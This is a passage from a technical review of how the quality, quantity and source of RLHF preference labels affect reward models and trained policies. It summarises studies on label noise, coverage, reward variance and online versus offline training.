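How the developer trains on noisy labels also matters. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs of reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. By the formula, those labels are equivalent to about 400 clean comparisons. Ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.88 on the flipped labels and 0.99 on clean ones. With the corrected loss, DPO scored 0.99 on the flipped labels too. The task was easy, and the team had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment,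 so a few hundred clean labels may have been enough. Still, the corrected loss restored the score without any new labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler tried generic remedies with less success. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help, and a higher dropout rate, another way to limit overfitting, made results worse. Discarding low-confidence pairs did help with some kinds of noise.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, varied both label quality and label quantity across more than 12,000 training runs. They used gold reward models as simulated raters, assumed that raters err more often on closer pairs, and judged each new reward model by how good an output it picked from 500 candidates. One set of runs used 40,000 labels and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. Another kept the noise level fixed and varied the number of labels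 from 5,000 to 40,000. If errors had been equally likely on every pair, the first range would have changed the number of effective comparisons by a factor of 14. The second changed it by a factor of eight. Lower error rates and more labels both raised the quality of the chosen outputs.

When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, the Bradley-Terry reward model did better than an ordinary classifier that learned to label each output separately as a winner or a loser. The classifier did better at higher error rates. Switching between them takes no rater time, so it is worth trying before paying for cleaner labels.

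The same study also found that having simulated raters compare answers to two different prompts produced better reward models than having them compare answers to the same prompt. The gain was largest when the answers to a single prompt were similar in quality, and random pairs from one policy were about as similar as deliberately matched pairs. A gold reward model can easily score answers to unrelated questions on one scale. People probably couldn't do this as reliably, and a higher flip rate might cancel the gain.

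### Why larger datasets can be worth less

Labels are not interchangeable, and adding more does not always improve a reward model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of up to seven billion parameters on four public preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy rose with the number of training examples. The steepest gains were 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, on a dataset called SafeRLHF, and larger models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF produced better RewardBench scores than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

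SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the outputs and in how their creators collected the labels, so the comparison doesn't show that one SafeRLHF label is 14 times as reliable as one from HH-RLHF. SafeRLHF did best on the benchmark's safety questions at every size, while HH-RLHF did best on reasoning. The comparison is better evidence that labels should concern the kind of output the reward model will score.

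In an even more extreme case, Liu and colleagues report that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial human-checked set gave almost no improvement. After curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Curation changed both which pairs were in the data and how accurate their labels were, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

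Shen and colleagues also deliberately flipped labels. With 30% flipped, most reward models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, and the worst case kept 79%. These losses are much smaller than the formula seems to suggest, because accuracy depends only on which output scores higher. The models' predicted probabilities did move towards 0.5 as the noise increased, as the expression for $q$ implies. At 30% noise, a pair that the judge would decide 90–10 gets labels that split 66–34, and the score difference that the reward model learns shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. The ranking stays the same, but the policy then trains on much smaller reward differences against the same KL penalty. Reward model accuracy can therefore understate how much noise harms the policy.

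### Coverage: what old outputs cannot teach

The effective-comparisons formula counts labels without asking which outputs they concern. Coverage theory asks how well the outputs in the data represent those that the trained policy will produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define a coverage coefficient $C$ by

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

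where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ is the policy of interest. If $\pi$ gives some answer 10% of the time and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives it 0.1% of the time, then $C$ is at least 100, and a laboratory would have to sample about 1,000 old outputs to see that answer once.

Offline methods such as DPO need $C$ to be finite for every policy that training might reach, a condition called global coverage. Suppose the starting policy gives answers X and Y equally often and never gives Z. All the labels then compare X with Y, and DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy that gives X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time has the same loss as one that gives X 6%, Y 4% and Z 90%, although no rater has seen Z. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when the scores implied by the policy are almost exactly right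 on every output in the data.

Online methods such as PPO measure the KL penalty on the policy's own new samples, so a policy that drifted towards output C would start producing it and incur the penalty. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, and the data has to cover only policies within that distance. For both kinds of method, the upper bound on the loss of quality is proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the learned scores on the old outputs. Online methods can use a smaller $C$ because it has to account only for these nearby policies.

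The theorem explains why samples near the current policy help, but it can't be used to estimate how much they help. With scores between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the limit on the KL divergence is 200, several times what Song and colleagues measured in their DPO runs. They also acknowledge that the local coefficient can grow exponentially with the divergence allowed.

The paper's online method needs no new human labels. It trains with DPO on the same comparisons and adds unlabelled samples from the policy to control the KL divergence. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding these samples raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

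Kim and colleagues extend the argument to fresh comparisons, using a model in which each round runs DPO on a new batch. The first batch has to be large, roughly the size of the coverage coefficient, because the starting policy seldom produces the outputs that matter. Training on that batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more relevant outputs and each label is more informative. A learner restricted to the starting policy's outputs needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. A learner that gets fresh comparisons each round needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds how far the policy may have to move.

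If $R = 7$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and $C = e^R \approx 1{,}100$, as in one of their worst cases, then ignoring constants, the offline learner needs about 110,000 labels and the online one about 5,000. Real ratios could be very different, since the proof covers only a simple class of policies that includes the best one, and the offline figure is for the worst case. Ackermann and colleagues' argument depends on the reward model having limited capacity, but here learning from old outputs takes more labels even when the model can represent the preferences perfectly.

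The analysis also suggests when to buy the labels. Steady progress requires large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the remaining errors are small. In theory, two rounds are enough if half the outputs in each batch come from the current policy and half from a fixed set chosen to cover the possibilities evenly. That would suit a laboratory with high set-up costs per round, although choosing such a set for a real language model would be much harder than in the simplified setting of the proof.

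Label quality and coverage meet in the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, where the number of labels needed is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is another measure of coverage, which compares how much output features vary under the policies that training could reach with how much they vary in the data. It is large when the data hardly varies in some direction that matters. Halving $\kappa$ halves the number of labels needed, and so does raising reliability from 70% to about 78%. The two effects multiply, so better raters and fresher outputs each reduce the number of labels needed by the same proportion, whether or not the other has improved. A laboratory can estimate $\eta$ by having some pairs judged twice, provided that its raters do not share errors. It has no similarly simple way to measure $\kappa$ for a large neural network, so it has to estimate the benefit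 of better coverage from training experiments.

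## Experiments on reward model accuracy and the trained model

Better raters and more on-policy samples usually improve the policy through the reward model, so their value depends on whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. The experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, the policy's quality rises smoothly as the reward model improves. In one, the reward model gained 19 points on a standard benchmark and the policy got slightly worse.

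### Measured over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs from the starting policy, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these models using either PPO with no KL penalty or *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces $n$ outputs and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

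If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops rising. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so reducing $\beta$ by a fifth raises both the peak's height and the $d$ at which it occurs by 25%. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

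In the PPO runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The formula therefore gives the same gold score at $d = 1$ for all of them, and the curves separate only as the policy moves further from its starting point. A short training run could easily fail to show the benefit of a better reward model.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Beyond that, more labels always helped. Four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. This threshold is a problem for plans with many rounds of collection. If a laboratory spread 8,000 labels over four rounds and trained each reward model only on the latest batch, each model would have only 2,000 labels.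 Keeping the earlier labels in the training data would avoid this. The threshold may also be lower for newer models, since Aouad and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to their results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

Under their theory, the amount of optimisation a developer can safely apply, measured by KL divergence, should also grow with the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so twice as many labels support a choice among roughly twice as many candidates. The growth in peak quality kept about the same shape when the team added enough noise that a third of the labels differed from the gold evaluator's ranking.

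DPO trains without a separate reward model but still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the PPO formula also fitted DPO and similar methods well. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the fact that quality rises and then falls.

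Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more labels. They found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a laboratory could judge a reward model from a test set alone. But their set-up met two favourable conditions, neither of which holds for most benchmarks: the test pairs came from the same policy that optimisation started from, and the same gold evaluator judged both the test pairs and the final outputs.

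### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Ivison and colleagues used the RewardBench benchmark to test the link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it. They trained reward models of two sizes on two datasets. One was UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons with AI-generated labels, and the other combined UltraFeedback with five more datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy's average score over 11 tests was 56.8.

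| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-16 sampling | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The extra data raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The 0.6-point drop could be chance, but a real 18.8-point improvement in the reward model should have produced a visible gain in the policy. At both sizes, the reward model trained on the mixture produced the worse policy.

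The mixture probably did worse because the added labels were not as good. Ivison and colleagues suspect in particular that those from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, were noisy. If so, adding more but poorer labels improved the benchmark score without improving the policy. PPO drew its prompts from UltraFeedback, which would favour reward models trained only on that dataset, but the mixture still did worse, by 1.0 point at the smaller size and 1.3 at the larger, when the team added mathematics and coding prompts.

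Changing the preference data had a much larger effect than changing the reward model. Training the policy with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave policy averages from 51.5 to 61.0. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human comparisons, did about as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530. These datasets also differ in their prompts and outputs, but one experiment changed only the labels. UltraFeedback contains an overall score for each output and separate ratings of particular qualities. Labels based on the average of the separate ratings gave a policy average of 61.0, against 60.3 for labels based on the overall score. That 0.7-point gain equals the average advantage of PPO over DPO across five datasets.

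The lowest average came from votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Training on them cut the policy's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The votes may well have accurately recorded what those users preferred, in which case collecting them more carefully would not have helped, and the laboratory would have needed different raters or instructions.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the final policies. They sampled 16 outputs from an eight-billion-parameter policy for each of 8,000 prompts, then used each of nine well-known reward models to choose the pairs for DPO. They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored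 slightly below the policy before DPO, though within the margin of error. One of these four was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Of the measures the team calculated from an earlier set of human votes, plain accuracy best predicted the policies' scores. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole chatbots in the right order barely predicted them. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker prompt categories predicted the scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final results.

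Nine policies are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The study's headline correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to exaggerate that measure's correlation. The accuracy test also had an advantage over RewardBench, because users of the same website provided its labels and later judged the policies.

RewardBench may have failed partly because some developers over-optimised their reward models for it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, mostly from unpublished user prompts, and compared reward models' scores on the two versions. The scores agreed less for other developers' models than for those the team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original.

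Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the results of best-of-16 sampling across 113 reward models, but they predicted PPO results much less well. In 17 PPO training runs, very weak reward models gave poor policies, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained the policy to about the same level. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have. Its subject is narrower, so it is hard to say whether the same approach would work for general training.

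### When label noise is the only difference

Much of the confusion comes from treating accuracy as a single property. In the simple case of normally distributed quality and independent normal noise, accuracy determines everything about how well best-of-n sampling works. A reward model with accuracy $a$ achieves a fraction

$$\sin\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

of the gain that a perfect one would achieve. That comes to 31% of the gain at 60% accuracy, 59% at 70%, 81% at 80% and 95% at 90%. Even in this ideal case, the benefit of ten more points of accuracy halves between the low end of the range and the high end.

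Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined how closely real reward models follow such a rule. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which made 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the policy's gain as a share of the gain from training directly on the gold evaluator.

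The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because equally accurate reward models could produce policies with quite different results. In some combinations the gold score levelled off under heavy optimisation, as it would if noise were the only problem. In others it fell, so those reward models must have had errors more systematic than noise.

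The team also studied how to allocate labels in the test set used to measure accuracy. For a fixed number of outputs, having more outputs per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five outputs takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the team instead counted comparisons by a simulated, imperfect rater, extra outputs per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, though the benefit shrank quickly, and they gave no significant advantage in predicting PPO results. These findings apply to testing, which takes a small share of the budget, and do not settle how to collect training labels.

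Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models and worse with the most accurate ones. They trained small policies to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping each reward model's training at different points.

This is weak evidence against accuracy. Other reward models judged the final policies, and their accuracies, between 70% and 78%, were hardly better than those of the best reward models used in training. They could therefore give a policy a lower score even where it had improved. Longer training also changes how widely a reward model's scores vary, not only how it ranks outputs. On two of the three tasks, the reward model that trained the best policy had more variable scores than the most accurate one. On the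 third, factuality, its scores varied less.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why the spread of scores matters. PPO, like other policy gradient methods, makes outputs that score above the policy's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If the policy's likely outputs all get nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the scores rank those outputs perfectly.

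The *reward variance* on a prompt $x$ measures this spread:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the reward model's scores for two outputs that the policy produces independently. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and only on gaps between outputs that this policy tends to produce.

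For example, suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and their true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks all three pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.00007. Another scores them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but its variance is 1,600 times as large, and it pushes the policy strongly towards the best answer.

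The main theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by any fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi$ is the starting policy. In the example, the minimum time is about 12 times longer with the perfectly accurate reward model, since 12 is roughly the cube root of 1,600. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small at the start. That alone would not prove that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once the policy began to move. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time.

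Multiplying all the scores by 40 would raise their variance, but only by changing the units. The team's experiments therefore put every reward model on the same scale first, so that a higher variance means that the model separates the policy's likely outputs better.

Two further theorems apply to a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output. The first is that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at raising true quality, while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if it gives a much higher score to one good output. The second is that a reward model that works well for one starting policy can be nearly useless for another, because the two policies produce different outputs. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model may raise true quality quickly at first but makes over-optimisation more likely later.

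The team used a strong public reward model as the gold evaluator and relabelled the UltraFeedback data with it. They then trained five reward models on the same prompts, replacing anywhere from none to all of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs sampled from the starting policy. They also compressed the gold evaluator's scores to make a reward model with perfect rankings but low variance. The table gives accuracy on the starting policy's outputs and on the UltraFeedback outputs, which came from other models.

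| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
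| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Replacing all the old pairs with on-policy pairs raised accuracy on the policy's outputs by 7.3 points and doubled the reward variance. The first quarter of on-policy pairs accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the last quarter for only 0.4. Adding the last quarter also lowered accuracy on the UltraFeedback outputs by ten points. A laboratory that already has many older comparisons therefore has good reason to keep some of them.

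Anyone who tested the five reward models only on UltraFeedback outputs would have picked the wrong one. The model with no on-policy pairs was the most accurate on those outputs but the least accurate on the outputs it would have to score. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

The team then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The compressed version of the gold evaluator raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models did better than the gold evaluator. That advantage would not necessarily last, because with longer training, true quality under a learned reward model levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

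After one pass of training, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because the calculation covers only a handful of reward models, and the team designed one of them to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy.

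### Which outputs, which policy and how much optimisation

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on outputs from the model they were training, although Razin and colleagues' results suggest that a laboratory should always do so. Compared with the original benchmark, using these outputs raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered the correlation for best-of-n sampling from 0.75 to 0.64.

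Wen and colleagues trained their reward models on the same pairs and varied only how many labels were wrong. A reward model trained on noisier labels tends to do worse on almost any test, so a laboratory can learn a lot from an existing test set about whether new raters have improved its reward model. Razin and colleagues used equally good labels but varied which outputs they covered. Only a test on the policy's outputs could show which coverage was better, so a laboratory that wants to know whether fresh comparisons have helped needs labelled pairs from the current policy.

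The quality of the outputs in the test pairs also affects how well reward model accuracy predicts the trained model's performance. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs of one of the best outputs and a middling one, while pairs of a middling and a poor output worked better for best-of-n sampling. PPO changes the policy more, so its later outputs are mostly good, and the reward model has to distinguish good outputs from very good ones. Because the outputs in such pairs are close in quality, the most relevant test labels are also likely to be the least reliable.

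Some ranking errors harm training more than others. For instance, an error on two outputs that the policy almost never produces has little effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does to policy gradient training. Across several datasets and model families, these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

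A reward model also has to suit the policy. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they had started from a different model. Even some reward models descended from the same Llama 3.1 base model as the policy were unsuitable, because the two had been trained separately from that base. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Razin and colleagues similarly found that the best of four public reward models varied from one policy to another. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe for a successful reward model instead of using the finished model. The comparisons bought with a label budget therefore stay useful longer than the reward model does, since a laboratory can reuse them to train a new reward model from its latest policy.

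The amount of optimisation explains much of the remaining disagreement. Best-of-16 sampling only chooses among outputs that the starting policy already produces, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this. Benchmark accuracy predicts results well in this setting. PPO repeatedly changes the policy and can move it towards outputs where the reward model is wrong. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also gave better results on a chat benchmark and about 3% higher accuracy in a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference to coding.

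In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that evaluators with similar benchmark accuracy can produce very different policies. They compared two AI judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, and the team used each judge to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

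To find out why, the team checked how often a judge reached the correct verdict for a wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, the judge that caused the collapse did this in 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, and the other judge in 20% to 40%. A policy can learn to use bullet points without becoming more sympathetic, so a judge that relies on them is easy to exploit. The comparison involves only two judges, and a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. The results also depend on another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' explanations matched them.

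Lai and colleagues then trained judges to match the reference explanations as well as the correct verdicts. At 14 billion parameters, this reduced right verdicts for wrong reasons from 47% to 29% on one benchmark, while accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%. Policies trained with such judges did consistently better across several kinds of task. Human raters could supply similar information by marking the passages they like and dislike, which adds little time when the answers are long. It is still unknown whether their reasons would help as much as the AI-written ones, and benchmark accuracy would be a poor test of this.

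## Experiments that change the samples but keep the human labels fixed

If online training does better than offline training from the same labels, a laboratory can get that gain however it spends the rest of its human feedback budget. Ivison and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found a small average advantage for PPO over DPO, but the two algorithms differ in more than the source of the outputs they train on.

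### One loss function, two sources of outputs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed that difference by using the same loss for both kinds of training. The loss, called IPO, works on pairs like DPO's. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, it is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

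At the team's default $\beta$ of 0.1, the target is 5. Training therefore pushes the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's toward about 150 times its starting value.

The offline runs applied this loss to a fixed set of labelled pairs. For the online runs, the team used the same pairs to train a preference model, which is similar to a reward model but reads two outputs together and predicts which is better. At each step, the policy produced two new outputs per prompt, the preference model picked the better one, and the same loss updated the policy.

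The four datasets covered summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies and Chatbot Arena conversations. A gold evaluator with 11 billion parameters, trained on the original human labels, relabelled every pair and later judged the policies. The policies and preference models each had 770 million parameters. The team measured how often each policy beat a strong fixed policy and plotted this win rate against KL divergence from the starting policy. The comparison favoured offline training in one respect, because the team tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

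In both cases, quality rose with KL divergence and then fell. At the same divergence, the online policies were generally better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. Their lead was larger for summaries and helpful replies than for the other two datasets.

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations. One was coverage, since an online run trains on a wider variety of outputs. They saved all the labelled pairs from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Variety was therefore not enough, and the policy mostly needed to train on outputs it was likely to produce at the time. Light shuffling did no harm, so the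 match doesn't have to be exact.

Poor outputs in the old data were not the main problem either. The team sampled new pairs from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the gold evaluator label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. Training worked better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting policy. Evidently, correct labels on excellent outputs can be of little use to a policy that rarely produces such outputs.

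The explanation based on classification was half right. A policy trained on pairs can also classify them, by picking the output that has gained more probability since training began. The preference models did classify pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. But among the offline policies, those that classified more accurately did not write better outputs. The online policies ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly and still wrote better outputs. The loss depends only on the gap between two outputs, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. In every run, the preferred outputs in the original data became less likely, and the drop was steepest in the offline runs. A laboratory therefore can't judge an offline run by how well the policy ranks labelled pairs.

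The team also replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the better output of each pair. Online training still beat offline training except on the Chatbot Arena data, where offline training was sometimes slightly better. Shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap with this loss.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster, so coverage may explain more of the online-offline gap at larger sizes. Even 11 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the online-offline gap would eventually close.

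Sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer, so it is odd that online training helps at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training have the same best solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the optimum. In practice, online training usually does better. The paper compares possible reasons in summarisation experiments that use DPO for both online and offline training. The best-supported reason is that recognising a good answer is easier to learn than writing one. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the labels, and online training then has to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule. This fits the higher accuracy of Tang and colleagues' preference models. If this explanation is right, online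 training should help least on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how many times they updated the policy before they refreshed the copy that generates its training outputs. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a ready-made reward model scored the responses to ordinary user requests. Even the offline runs used outputs from the starting model, so the runs differed only in how old the outputs were allowed to get. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

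| Updates between refreshes | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On user requests, an interval of ten gave nearly the full gain, but an interval of 100 made training too unstable. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the policy went through in 32 updates, so with an interval of 100 it would have trained on the same outputs about three times. Together with Tang and colleagues' light shuffling, this suggests that training can tolerate slightly old samples but not very old ones.

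Human raters could not keep up with even the slower schedule. A run of 1,500 updates with a refresh every ten updates has 150 rounds. Set-up alone would cost $750,000 at the $5,000 per round assumed in the earlier cost example. Refreshing this often makes sense only when a program or a reward model does the scoring.

The gains on user requests came with other drawbacks. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so answers grew longer during training, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep. Online training on user requests alone also cut mathematics accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task together avoided that drop.

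### When older pairs do as well or better

Other experiments have found little or no advantage for on-policy pairs. In most of them, a ready-made reward model serves as the gold evaluator for both old and new outputs. This requires no new human labels, but it assumes that the labels on new outputs are as reliable as those on old ones. A lab's own reward model would probably be less accurate on the new outputs.

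*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared DPO training on UltraFeedback outputs, which came from other models, with DPO training on outputs sampled from the starting policy. On-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.7 points more than UltraFeedback pairs on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points more on coding prompts, but did about three points worse on creative writing and personal recommendations. These are small categories of one benchmark, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. With the same number of pairs in each run, the overall win rate was 27.9% for UltraFeedback pairs, 27.3% for on-policy pairs and 29.4% for an equal mixture of the two.

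A pair can also combine one on-policy output with one from another model. In *AIR* (2025), benchmark scores with such pairs were 1.4 points higher than with only other models' outputs and 2.6 points higher than with only on-policy outputs.

Which source is better may depend on how much training the policy has already had. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several small open models two rounds of DPO and tried every order of old and on-policy pairs. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for three of the models.

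| Training pairs | Llama-3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Old | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Old, then old | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Old, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then old | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

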